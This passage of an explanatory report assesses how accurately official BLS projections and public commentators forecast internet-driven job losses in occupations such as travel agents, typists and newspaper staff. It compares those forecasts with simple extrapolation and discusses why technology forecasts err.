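The protection weakened in March 2024, when the National Association of Realtors agreed to pay $418 million to settle lawsuits over commissions. It also agreed to ban offers of pay to buyers' agents on the listing services, and to require agents to get a written agreement from buyers before showing them homes. Lake (2024), in *Real-estate agents are going extinct just like travel agents did*, quoted the finance professor Andrew Spieler as saying "You just don't need them" about both real-estate agents and travel agents.

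The new rules took effect in August 2024, but commissions for buyers' agents stayed near 2.4 percent over the following year, partly because sellers could still offer to pay the buyer's agent outside the listing service. BLS's count of 532,200 agents is too early to show any effect on jobs, but BLS projected 3 percent growth by 2034. Spieler's forecast has no date, so it could still come true.

### Insurance agents, stockbrokers and car dealers

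Insurance agents had some of the same protection because every state requires them to have a license. However, a licensed insurer can sell thousands of policies through a website with very few agents. BLS says that many customers now research and buy policies online, but it expects agents to stay in demand because many others lack the time or knowledge to choose a policy, and because agents also help with claims.

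The Bureau of Labor Statistics has been too cautious in its forecasts for insurance sales agents. The 2018 edition of its *Insurance Sales Agents* projected growth from 475,900 jobs to about 524,200 by 2028, but employment had already exceeded that projection by 48,000 in 2025. The extra growth is more likely due to an unforeseen rise in demand for insurance than to the licensing requirement, which applied throughout.

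Stockbrokers are a better test of whether licensing protects jobs, because they must pass exams and register with the industry's regulator, yet the web still took over part of their work. Investors can now make simple stock purchases online without a broker, and automated systems have reduced the need for traders. Brokerage firms must still register, but they don't need a broker for each online customer.

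The growth in the table is therefore misleading about stockbrokers. In 2024 banks and other lenders employed 54 percent of the people in this category, many of whom sell accounts and loans. The securities industry employed 32 percent, or about 165,000. In 2025 the securities industry employed more personal financial advisors (192,160) than these sales agents (173,040), according to BLS. Without a matching count from the 1990s, it isn't possible to say whether the number of stockbrokers in the narrow sense fell. The clearest evidence against a sudden collapse is that FRED shows 315,000 full-time employees in the wider occupation in both 2000 and 2003, despite online trading and a stock market crash.

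Car dealers had the strongest legal protection. State franchise laws generally stop a carmaker that has independent dealers from selling new cars directly to the public. Tesla, which never had such dealers, has won the right to sell directly in many states but not all. Press expected shoppers to compare and screen durable goods online, and car buyers do. But they still go to a dealer for a test drive, a trade-in, a loan or a repair.

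Car dealers employed roughly 1.2 million people in 2000 and 1.3 million in recent years, according to the BLS payroll survey. That count includes mechanics and office staff, so it is a poor measure of sales jobs. Franchise laws protect the dealer's business, but a dealer who sells more cars online can still employ fewer salespeople.

### Did jobs with one task disappear?

Matt Sigelman, who heads the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, argues in *How the Internet Rewired Work* (2025) that the web generally eliminated jobs built around one routine task, such as booking trips, reading meters or making sales calls. Most other jobs combine judgment, coordination and hands-on work, so the web replaced some of their tasks and changed the rest. BLS similarly describes occupations as complex combinations of tasks that technology tends to change gradually.

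Real estate and insurance agents do many things besides passing on information, and both occupations grew. In the securities industry, routine orders moved to the web, but demand for advice remained.

It is hard to tell how many tasks a job has before seeing what happens to it. Baen and Guttery thought that real estate agents existed partly because buyers and sellers lacked information, which makes selling houses sound like a job with one main task. But travel agents also planned tours and advised nervous travelers, and BLS expected that work to keep their numbers growing. It is much easier to call booking their "one core task" in hindsight. A fair test would use task lists from the 1990s to rank several hundred occupations and then check which ones shrank.

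The rule also fails for some jobs outside this group. Reporters do varied work that requires judgment, but they lost jobs because advertisers left. Bank tellers did a lot of routine cash handling, yet their numbers rose for decades after the first cash machines. The number of tasks matters less when the web removes the money that pays for a job, or when the technology also makes banks want more branches.

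One of Sigelman's historical examples, that secretarial jobs fell by nearly 60 percent between 1970 and 1980, is also doubtful. BLS counted about 3.2 million secretaries in 1998. If the number had been level since 1980, his figure would imply about 8 million in 1970, or roughly one American worker in ten, which is very hard to believe.

### The jobs the forecasts left out

Sigelman points to 65,000 social media managers and 200,000 information security analysts as jobs that few people could have imagined in 1998. Together these jobs total more than three times the number of travel agent jobs lost since then, but fewer than the roughly 377,000 jobs newspaper publishers have lost since 2000. He thinks the internet added the most jobs in warehouses and delivery, growth that forecasters also mostly missed.

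BLS did forecast some of the growth in computer jobs. In 1999 it expected the number of computer support specialists to double by 2008 and the number of database administrators to grow by 77 percent. But it couldn't project occupations that its categories didn't yet include, such as web developers.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much new work appears over time. It estimates that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles introduced after 1940, meaning that in 1940 the titles were missing from an index the Census Bureau uses to sort the job descriptions people write on their forms. When Census staff see a new description often enough, managers consider adding it. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that merely reworded old ones.

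The index doesn't record how many people hold each title, so they had to estimate it for each broader occupation:

workers in new titles = workers in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

If an occupation has 100,000 workers and 50 titles, 20 of them new, the formula counts 40,000 people as doing new work, even if most of them hold old titles. Autor and colleagues checked the method against the 1940 census, which kept people's original answers. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in them, but not proportionally more. The 60 percent estimate may therefore be somewhat high.

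New job titles don't necessarily describe new work. The index gained "sommelier" in 2010 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018, years after people had begun doing both jobs. Many additions, such as "drama therapist", reflect changing tastes or higher incomes and have no obvious link to technology.

The estimate is still useful for judging forecasts. If new job titles had appeared at a steady rate for 78 years, about 11 percent of employment would have moved into new titles each decade. A ten-year forecast that lists only the jobs a technology might destroy leaves out a large part of the labor market.

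The 60 percent figure is much weaker evidence about the web, which the public had used for only about a third of the period. The figure isn't broken down by technology, and the index can't measure lost work because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete job titles from it. The figure therefore can't show that the web created more jobs than it destroyed.

Autor and colleagues came closer to answering that question by matching the text of US patents to occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced. A 1976 mail-processing machine counted as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians. Augmentation led to new job titles and more jobs, while automation led to fewer jobs and no new titles. To test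 whether the inventions were the cause, they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the results held.

They also found signs that automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980 than before, while augmentation has not raised it any more strongly. They warn that their measures are too rough to settle the point. Office computers and factory robots also spread after 1980, so the web's share of the effect is unknown.

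The new jobs often went to different people from those who lost the old ones. A typist who lost her job in 2000 was unlikely to become an information security analyst, even if as many jobs were created as lost. Before 1980, much new work was in factories and offices and paid middle-level wages. Since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, for people without college degrees, in low-paid personal and health services.

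## Official job projections compared with simple extrapolation

BLS overestimated the number of travel agents in 2006 by 74 percent and the number of cashiers in 2008 by only about 5 percent. Either example alone would misrepresent its record. A fairer test compares the accuracy of BLS projections for several hundred occupations with the accuracy of simply extrapolating past trends. BLS adopted this kind of comparison after H.O. Stekler and Rupin Thomas, two outside researchers it had hired, recommended it in 2005.

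### The projections for 2006

Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, compared BLS's projections with four simple methods. Two repeated past growth, one from the previous ten years and the other from the previous five. A third used a trend line through all the years from 1986 to 1996. The fourth kept each occupation's share of total employment constant.

The average error for each method is the absolute percent error averaged across occupations, first with equal weight for every occupation and then with more weight for larger ones. The "misplaced jobs" column gives the share of all jobs that a forecaster would have had to move to a different occupation to match what happened.

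| Method | Misplaced jobs | Average error | Average error, weighted by size | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 7.6% | 26.9% | 15.3% | 66.2% |
| Trend line, 1986–96 | 7.9% | 28.9% | 16.1% | 64.7% |
| Fixed shares | 8.1% | 29.0% | 16.4% | 67.7% |
| Ten-year growth repeated | 9.6% | 32.3% | 21.2% | 66.9% |
| Five-year growth repeated | 9.5% | 32.4% | 20.2% | 64.0% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections were the most accurate on the first three measures, but they only narrowly beat the trend line. Repeating past growth did worst, probably because it assumes that every one-off jump in the past decade will happen again in the next.

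Two of the simple methods predicted whether occupations would grow or shrink more accurately than BLS did. One of them assumed that each occupation's share of total employment would stay fixed. Because BLS had projected that total employment would grow by 14 percent, this method predicted 14 percent growth for every occupation. It got the direction right for the 67.7 percent of occupations that grew, slightly more often than BLS did.

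The BLS projections were weak for occupations that the web and office software affected. BLS projected growth of 6.2 percent for data entry keyers, but their number fell by 28.1 percent. It projected growth of 3.7 percent for switchboard operators, whose number fell by 25.3 percent. It correctly projected declines for typists and computer operators but underestimated both. Typists declined by 72.6 percent, compared with a projected 15.4 percent, and computer operators by 55.3 percent, compared with a projected 32.1 percent.

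Some of the measured error comes from changes in how BLS classified jobs. BLS changed its classification in 1999, so Wyatt could include only about half of the occupations. BLS also tightened its definition of a manager, which is the most likely reason its count of managers fell from 8.3 million in 1998 to 5.9 million in 2006. The average error for managers was 67 percent, more than double the figure for all occupations.

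BLS did a little better on industries. It got the direction right for 72.4 percent of them, compared with 67.4 percent for extrapolating the previous ten years' growth. It projected that newspapers would lose 47,400 jobs between 1996 and 2006, and they lost 82,000. It expected banks and other deposit-taking institutions to lose 73,500 jobs, but they gained 264,500.

### How much the 2008 recession explains

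Byun, Henderson and Toossi (2015), in *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections*, reviewed the projections for 2006, 2008 and 2010. Each time, BLS had projected that payroll employment would grow by 1.3 or 1.4 percent a year. It actually grew by 1.3 percent a year to 2006 and 0.8 percent a year to 2008, and it shrank by 0.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2010.

Most of the last error came from the recession. BLS had assumed that unemployment would be 4.0 percent in 2010, but it was 9.6 percent. The assumption was too optimistic even without a recession, because BLS had copied the rate from 2000, the peak of the technology boom. Other government agencies had assumed between 4.5 and 5.2 percent. Byun and colleagues estimated that a more realistic assumption would have reduced the error by about one percentage point, leaving 4.6 points that came mostly from the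 recession. BLS has since used an estimate of the unemployment rate that the economy can sustain.

The biggest error was in manufacturing, and the recession doesn't explain it. BLS expected the number of manufacturing jobs to stay nearly level in all three periods, but it fell by between 17 and 23 percent in each, including the one that ended in 2006, before the recession. Extrapolating past growth gave slightly smaller errors. Extrapolation also did better for communications, which includes telephone companies. BLS assumed that a burst of hiring in the late 1990s would last and projected growth of 0.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, but employment fell by 3.6 percent a year. Extrapolating from the whole previous decade would have given the boom less weight.

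BLS projections were more accurate than extrapolating past growth in about half of the broad sectors that Byun and colleagues examined. On average, the difference in accuracy in those sectors was more than twice as large as in the sectors where BLS was less accurate. They left occupations out of the comparison because converting the new categories back to the old ones would have required too many assumptions.

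BLS evaluated its occupational projections again in a series of short reviews, beginning with *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2002–12. The reviews compare the projections with a baseline that holds each occupation's share of employment fixed, rather than one that assumes past growth will repeat. BLS measures error by adding up the differences, in percentage points, between projected and actual shares of employment across the detailed occupations it could compare.

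| Period | Projected growth | Actual growth | BLS error | Fixed-share error | Reduction by BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 14.8% | 0.9% | – | – | – |
| 2004–14 | 13.0% | 3.4% | 13.6 | 15.6 | 13% |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 14.5 | 15.8 | 8% |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 4% |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |

The recession's effect is clear in the first three rows of growth figures, and BLS attributes the gap to it. The error later reversed, with employment growing twice as fast as projected between 2014 and 2024. BLS attributes this to the recoveries after the recession and the pandemic. According to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*, the agency didn't evaluate its labor force or macroeconomic projections for that decade, so the size of each recovery's effect is unclear.

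Comparing shares removes most of this problem, since a weak economy lowers the projected total without necessarily changing the mix of jobs. Some of it remains because a recession reduces employment more for builders than for nurses. But the errors in shares didn't shrink as the recession receded. They were larger for 2014–24 than for any earlier period, although BLS also compared more occupations that time, which tends to raise the sum of the errors.

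The fixed-share error also measures how much the mix of jobs changed, because a forecaster who assumes no change is wrong by exactly that amount. The table therefore shows that BLS's research reduced this error by only 4 to 13 percent.

BLS did better at projecting broad groups than single occupations. For 2014–24, its error across 22 major groups was 9.6 points, compared with 11.5 for a forecast that kept each group's share of employment fixed. For office and administrative work alone, its error was 1.44 points, 30 percent smaller than the fixed-share forecast's 2.07. Analysts could more easily predict that clerical work's share of employment would fall than which clerical occupations would lose jobs.

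The reviews also report how often BLS got the direction of change right. It did so for 78 percent of occupations in both 2006–16 and 2008–18. The rates were 77 percent for 2012–22 and 86 percent for 2014–24, but those cover groups of occupations, which are easier to predict. BLS doesn't report how a simple rule would have scored, and Wyatt's result shows why that comparison matters. People choosing a career may care more about whether an occupation will grow faster than the economy as a whole. BLS got that right for 52 percent of occupations in 2008–18 and for 57 or 58 percent in the three earlier periods.

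### How much of the difference between occupations BLS predicted

Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used a statistic called R² to measure how well different kinds of information predicted the growth of occupations. The baseline is a forecaster who knows only the average growth rate and guesses it for every occupation. R² is the percentage by which the sum of the squared errors falls when the forecaster instead uses the best-fitting line through the projections. Useless projections would score 0 percent and perfect ones 100 percent.

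| Information used | Period | R² |
|---|---|---|
| BLS projections | 2000–10 | 16.3% |
| BLS projections | 2010–19 | 25.6% |
| Frey and Osborne's automation scores | 2010–19 | 18.5% |
| Offshorability scores | 2010–19 | 6.5% |
| BLS projections and automation scores together | 2010–19 | 33.9% |

R² makes the improvement sound larger than it is because it measures the reduction in squared error. An R² of 25.6 percent leaves 74.4 percent of the squared error, and the square root of 0.744 is 0.86, so the typical miss was only about 14 percent smaller than without the projections. For 2000–10 it was about 8 or 9 percent smaller. Atalay used about 100 groups of occupations and notes that every measure predicted less well for more detailed groups.

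The automation scores did surprisingly well for something that ignores demand, wages and population. The line that Atalay fitted to them was:

growth in an occupation's share of employment, 2010–19 = 10.5% − 22.7% × automation score

An occupation that scored 0 would have increased its share by 10.5 percent, and one that scored 1 would have lost 12.2 percent of its share. The scores were useful for ranking occupations, but reading a score of 1 as a forecast that the job would disappear was badly wrong over those nine years.

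The scores also contained information that BLS had missed. Adding them to the BLS projections raised the R² by 8.3 percentage points. Adding a second measure can never lower the R² of a fitted line, but the scores' effect was more than three times its margin of statistical uncertainty. Atalay used the combined line to adjust BLS's projections for 2019–29. For an occupation whose share of employment BLS expected to stay level, the adjusted forecast is a fall of about 6 percent if its automation score is 0.9 and a rise of about 8 percent if its score is 0.1. The adjustment assumes that the relationship of the 2010s will continue.

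The offshorability scores were the weakest predictors. Atalay averaged Blinder's scores with those of two other economists, Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer, and found a weak tendency for high-scoring occupations to grow more slowly. Ozimek had found no such tendency using Blinder's scores alone. The difference may be because Jensen and Kletzer give high scores to routine work, which also declines because of automation.

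Atalay's figures show that BLS's projections are informative, but he didn't test simple extrapolation, so his figures don't show whether the projections add information beyond the previous decade's trend.

### Occupations that writers said were under threat

In a 2022 article for BLS, Michael Handel followed 27 occupations that well-known works on robots and AI had cited as threatened. They included truck drivers, cashiers, journalists and fast-food workers, and together accounted for 31.2 million jobs in 2008. BLS had projected that employment in these occupations would grow by 7.8 percent by 2018. It grew by 7.5 percent, a little faster than total employment.

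That accuracy came from two errors that canceled out. BLS projected growth of 8.7 percent for ten occupations that only the newest technology threatened, but they grew by 13.9 percent. Earlier computing, including the web, had already affected the other 17. BLS projected growth of 7.1 percent for them, but they grew by 2.7 percent.

Handel didn't compare the BLS projections with simple extrapolation, but his figures make this possible. He gives each occupation's growth from 1999 to 2009, which can serve as the extrapolated forecast for 2008–18. Of the 24 occupations left after excluding one without full figures and two for which he warns against comparing the data, BLS was closer for 13 and extrapolation was closer for 11. The table shows the occupations that had fallen by more than 15 percent or grown by more than 40 percent in the earlier decade.

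| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | BLS projection 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% | Past growth |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% | Past growth |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% | Past growth |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% | Past growth |
| Welders | −16.6% | −2.3% | −0.9% | BLS |
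| Paralegals | +40.3% | +26.3% | +13.7% | BLS |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% | BLS |
| Personal financial advisors | +86.9% | +30.1% | +30.4% | BLS |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% | BLS |

BLS was better than extrapolation at recognizing that a boom would end. The number of interpreters, for example, had tripled and was unlikely to do so again. But BLS also tended to assume that steep declines would ease, and for four of the five shrinking occupations they mostly didn't. Nine occupations are too few to establish a rule, and the figures for past growth run a year beyond BLS's starting point, which slightly favors extrapolation. Even so, for occupations that were already shrinking, the recent trend was a better guide than the official projection.

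Steep declines are rare, however. Handel tracked 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018 and found that only 15 percent of them, with 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by 25 percent or more per decade. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by less than 10 percent per decade. He also found that most of the largest losses, such as those among data entry keyers, typists and sewing machine operators, were continuing effects of decades-old technologies.

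### Eighty years of job outlooks

In 2025 the economist Maxim Massenkoff tested BLS projections over a much longer period, using about eighty years of the agency's *Occupational Outlook*, a career guide that describes the prospects for each occupation. Much of the guide contains no numbers, so he used language models to turn the written descriptions into figures he could compare with later employment.

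Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* quotes two old forecasts by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 1974, the bureau expected the trend toward large shopping centers to reduce deliveries and therefore the need for truck drivers. In 1963, it expected supersonic airliners, which airlines ended up hardly using, to slow the growth in airline jobs because faster planes could carry more passengers without a matching increase in planes and crews.

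Massenkoff found that occupations with a favorable outlook grew considerably more than those with a poor one. But the outlooks were "not that much better than a naive forecast" that used only the previous decade's growth. He infers that jobs usually disappear over decades rather than years, so people choosing a career could have learned most of what they needed from recent trends.

This seems to conflict with Wyatt's review, in which repeating past growth did worst, because the two tests measure different things. Wyatt penalized a forecast for every percentage point by which it missed, so projecting another tripling of interpreters would have been penalized heavily. Massenkoff's finding, as Marginal Revolution describes it, concerns whether the occupations expected to grow more did so, and a forecast can be right about that while being far off on how much each one grew. His method may also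 understate BLS's skill, because any mistake in converting a vague paragraph into a number makes the original forecast look less accurate.

### Right direction, too little change

Heppner argues that BLS often gets the direction right but consistently underestimates how much the mix of jobs will change, by a factor of two to three. Atalay's results support this figure. For a fitted line, there is a simple relationship between the slope, the correlation (the square root of R²) and how widely the two sets of growth rates vary:

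spread of actual growth ÷ spread of projected growth = slope ÷ correlation

Occupations' actual growth rates varied a little more than twice as much as BLS had projected. The ratio, which is the slope divided by the correlation, was 2.1 for 2010–19 (1.079 ÷ 0.506) and 2.3 for 2000–10 (0.937 ÷ 0.404).

The slopes are close to 1, so when BLS projected one occupation to grow ten points faster than another, it did grow about ten points faster on average. The variation missing from the projections came from changes in both directions that BLS hadn't foreseen. Doubling every projection would exaggerate the changes BLS had foreseen without adding any of the others.

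### Why BLS is cautious

BLS economists explain part of this caution in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). They assume that technology will keep changing at about its past pace, and their methods aren't designed to capture very rapid change. They depart from the historical trend only if their research gives them clear expectations about how a technology will affect employment. They think new technologies displace workers more slowly than technologists usually expect.

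Photographic process workers, who develop film and make prints, met that standard. Their numbers hadn't begun to fall in the early 2000s, but digital cameras were already replacing film, and it was clear how businesses and families would use them. BLS adjusted its model and projected a 23.6 percent fall between 2004 and 2014. With 86,300 workers counted in 2004, that meant about 65,900 in 2014. The actual number that year was 28,800, and by 2023 it was 9,200.

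BLS correctly projected the direction and cause of the change, and it did better than extrapolation could have because employment had not been declining. But the job loss was nearly three times as large as projected, even though the analysts were confident enough to depart from the trend.

In the 2010s many people expected self-driving trucks to replace truck drivers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) didn't adjust its projections for the occupation because it thought regulation and safety concerns would delay the technology. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. If BLS had adjusted its projections for every widely discussed technology, it would have steered people away from a growing occupation.

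Forecasters who wait for clear evidence may not get it until a decline has started. In 1999, when few passengers booked flights online, an analyst waiting for such evidence would have had little reason to project the steep fall in travel agent jobs over the next few years. The same caution affects projections for jobs that technology creates. Heppner points out that BLS projected 23 percent growth for data scientists despite early signs of demand, but their number grew by 553 percent.

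## Errors that recur across the forecasts

BLS's caution led it to underestimate both declines, such as the collapse of photo processing, and growth, such as the rise of data science. Commentators outside government made bolder forecasts and different mistakes. The table shows how the main forecasts did on direction, size, timing and cause. A dash means a test doesn't apply, usually because employment moved the other way or the forecast was for growth.

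| Forecast | Claim | Outcome | Direction | Size | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifkin, 1995 | US jobs in long-term decline | 140.5 million in 1998, 170.3 million in 2025 | Wrong | – | – | – |
| Baen and Guttery, 1996 | Fewer real estate agents | +53% from 1998 to 2024 | Wrong | – | – | – |
| BLS, 1997 | Travel agents +24% by 2006 | −29% | Wrong | – | – | – |
| BLS, 1997 | Typists −15% by 2006 | −73% | Right | Too small | Right | Right |
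| Forrester, 1997 | $7.2 billion of online shopping in 2000 | $27.2 billion | Right | Too small | Too late | – |
| BLS, 1999 | Bank tellers −5.5% by 2008 | Still rising in 2008, −39% by 2025 | Wrong by 2008 | – | Too early | – |
| BLS, 1999 | Shop salespersons +14%, cashiers +17% by 2008 | Both totals within about 6% | Right | Right | Right | – |
| BLS, 1999 | Reporters +3% by 2008 | About +3%, then −28% by 2018 | Right | Right | Right | – |
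| OECD, 1999 | Travel agents hard hit | −55% from 1998 to 2025 | Right | No figure | No date | Mostly right |
| Forrester, 1999 | $184 billion of online shopping in 2004 | $70.3 billion | Right | Too large | Seven years early | – |
| Evans and Wurster, 2000 | Most newspapers can't survive without classifieds | Most survived, but jobs −82% by 2025 | Right | No figure | No date | Right |
| Forrester, 2002 | 3.3 million service jobs abroad by 2015 | No official count | Right | Unknown | Unknown | – |
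| BLS, 2004–14 | Photographic process workers −24% | −67% | Right | Too small | Right | Right |
| Readers of Blinder, 2007 | 40 million Americans out of work in 20 years | Offshorable occupations gained jobs overall in ten years | Wrong | – | – | – |
| Ballmer, 2008 | No printed newspapers by 2018 | About 5,600 newspapers left in 2024 | Right | Too large | Too early | Right |
| BLS, 2010–20 | Telemarketers +7% | −59% | Wrong | – | – | – |

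Only the BLS projections for shop staff and reporters passed every test that applied, and both were for growth. Every forecast of job loss that gave a figure either got the size of the loss wrong or can't be checked.

### Reading exposure as loss

Readers turned both Blinder's offshorability scores and Frey and Osborne's automation scores into forecasts of job loss. One common reading of Frey and Osborne, that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear in about 20 years, would require jobs to disappear much faster than they have in the past. Handel notes in his BLS article that an occupation that loses 25 percent of its jobs in each of two decades ends up 44 percent smaller. Few occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and only 3 percent shrank by half or more per decade.

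Such scores leave out costs, customers' attitudes and regulation, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Real estate agents lost control of home listings, as Baen and Guttery expected, but commission rules and inexperienced buyers kept them in work.

Such claims can differ widely from employment counts, as they did for tax preparers. Handel cites a writer who thought the leading tax program let a machine do the work of hundreds of thousands of preparers. BLS never counted as many as 100,000, although it misses many who work only in tax season. Its count rose from 69,000 in 2000 to 96,000 in 2008, while tax software was widely available.

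The scores do help to rank occupations, as Atalay found. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports that in Germany, too, occupations with high scores from the federal employment agency's research institute tended to grow more slowly. The institute gives certified tax assistants a score of 80 percent, but this does not mean that 80 percent of them will lose their jobs.

### Predicting change too early, then underestimating it

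Ballmer expected printed newspapers to disappear by 2018, and Americans' online spending reached $184 billion seven years later than Forrester forecast. Both were right about what the technology could do but underestimated how long customers and advertisers would take to change their habits. When decline came, it was often faster than the earlier trend had implied, as with travel agents after 2000 and newspapers after 2007.

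Recessions probably explain some of this. In *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future*, Graetz (2020) cites research showing that much of the decline in American middle-wage jobs over about 40 years happened during three recessions. Companies may put off reorganizing while sales are good, then do it all at once when they have to cut costs.

Some cases don't fit the pattern of declines that came later than forecast. Typing jobs were already disappearing quickly in the early 1990s, and Forrester's 1997 forecast of online shopping was too low. Retailing as a whole never had a steep fall that the web could explain. Any forecaster whose prediction failed, including Rifkin, can say it was merely early, so that defense is credible only if the decline has since happened.

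### Extending a trend past its turning point

Forrester assumed that the boom-time growth in online sales would continue, and in 1999 BLS assumed the same about data entry jobs. BLS also missed a turning point in total employment. In *Employment by occupation* (Monthly Labor Review, 2007), it projected 166.2 million jobs for 2016, but later counted 156.1 million. The difference came mostly from the recession that began soon after the projection.

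Professional futurists make the same mistake. The software engineer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and noticed that Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important just before it stopped.

Extrapolating past trends is still hard to beat, especially for occupations that are already shrinking. Predicting a turning point is worthwhile when there is a specific reason to expect one, as BLS had for photographic process workers.

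### Leaving out demand and new work

Many forecasts of job loss assumed a fixed amount of work. Even BLS, which does model demand, sometimes underestimated it. BLS expected the number of customer service representatives to rise by 18 percent between 2008 and 2018, but the number rose by 32 percent, despite automated phone systems and competition from call centers abroad. It also expected the number of people who move freight and stock by hand to fall slightly, but that number rose by 27 percent, perhaps because of online shopping.

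Moving work abroad can also create jobs at home. In *Do multinational firms export jobs?*, Oldenski (2019) reports that most American firms that increase their offshoring also hire more people in the United States. This is weak evidence by itself, because a growing firm tends to hire everywhere. But Wright (2013) estimated the job losses and gains separately for 2001 to 2007 and found that they roughly canceled out. Oldenski adds that less educated workers and people in routine jobs tend to lose, while more educated workers gain.

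New work is even harder to foresee, because much of it appears in companies that don't exist yet. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used Census data to divide American employers into those operating before 1978 and those that opened later. By 1998 the older firms had lost 5.7 million jobs, while the newer ones employed 45.7 million people, or 42 percent of the total. A survey of every employer in 1977 would have missed all of those 45.7 million jobs. Computers didn't necessarily create them, since firms open and close in any period. Esposito and Zhang also argue that statistics record lost jobs promptly and new work late, which makes the early effects of a technology look worse than they are.

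Demand doesn't always make up for job losses. It didn't for travel agents or newspapers, and it did only temporarily for bank tellers.

### Naming one cause, or judging a whole sector

People often blame the web for job losses that had several causes, such as those among travel agents and department store workers. They make similar claims about other technologies. BLS figures show the number of surgeons falling by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018, when surgical robots were getting a lot of attention, but Handel thinks robots were probably not the reason. One technology does explain most of the loss in a few jobs, such as film processing and video rental.

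Forecasters also generalized from the trades that shrank most to the workers around them. Video rental almost disappeared, but retailing as a whole barely shrank. Handel gives the example of writers who said self-driving trucks put three million truck drivers at risk. Only about 1.7 million of those drivers drove heavy trucks, and some of that group drove cement mixers rather than long-haul routes.

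Newspapers are the main exception, because most newspaper jobs depended on the same advertising. Retail could become another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that only four sectors will lose jobs by 2034, with most of the losses in retail trade.

### Exaggerated totals and underestimated losses

The table suggests that commentators exaggerated total job losses, while BLS underestimated losses in the occupations that shrank most. Part of this pattern comes from how people choose examples.

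Even if a forecaster's errors are random, too high as often as too low, the forecaster will have underestimated most of the losses among the occupations that shrank most. This is because occupations that do worse than expected are more likely to be in that group. Typists, telemarketers and photographic process workers became standard examples because they shrank so much.

A fairer test groups occupations by the growth BLS projected instead of the growth that occurred. Atalay's comparison of projected and actual growth is in effect such a test, and it showed little bias. BLS also underestimated some of the largest gains. It expected the number of fast-food and counter workers to rise by 14 percent between 2008 and 2018, but the number rose by 30 percent. BLS therefore seems to project too little change in either direction, rather than too many jobs.

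In Handel's figures, the underestimates for occupations that were already shrinking quickly look more like a real error. But Handel took his list from jobs that later writers had cited as threatened, so hindsight may have helped select those occupations too.

People remember the dramatic public forecasts. Rifkin's prediction of the end of work is much better known than the Commerce Department's correct prediction that shops would remain the main way to buy goods. The famous forecasts of mass job loss were exaggerated, but they are a poor sample of what people expected. Job loss was a minor theme in the press predictions that Book and Frontani collected, so most commentators of the time probably didn't exaggerate it.

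### How accurate technology forecasts are in general

People who score technology forecasts get very different results, partly because they choose different forecasters and forecasts. Luu scored futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that they all had poor records. Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86 percent accuracy, scored 7 percent, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent. Luu also scored people he remembered as good forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50 percent, but acknowledges that choosing them this way could bias the comparison. The better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes.

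Forecasts about computing have done better than most. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge the list of 100 innovations that Krugman used in his 1998 column. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communications. Open Philanthropy (2017) found Albright's method reasonable enough that it saw little point in repeating the exercise.

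Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They asked ten US Army scientists to score 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

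A forecast's measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system, even if no army had fielded it. They also dropped vague statements and treated "possible" as "will". Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule that allowed a ten-year forecast to be off by no more than three years. By that rule, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. Forecasts made with quantitative methods also did better.

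The stricter rule is more useful for predicting job losses, because a machine that nobody uses doesn't replace anyone. A forecaster has to be right about the technology, how quickly people adopt it and what happens to demand. In a hypothetical case where the chance of being right is 80 percent for the technology and 70 percent for each of the others, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three right is only 39 percent. This may be why writers in the 1990s were often right about what people would do online but wrong about jobs.

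As Kott and Perconti acknowledge, none of these scores accounts for the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says that most forecasts are too optimistic, but gives computers and mobile phones as examples of technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors.

### What happened to the workers

A forecast can be right about how many jobs an occupation will lose and still be a poor guide to what happens to its workers, because many of them retire or find other jobs.

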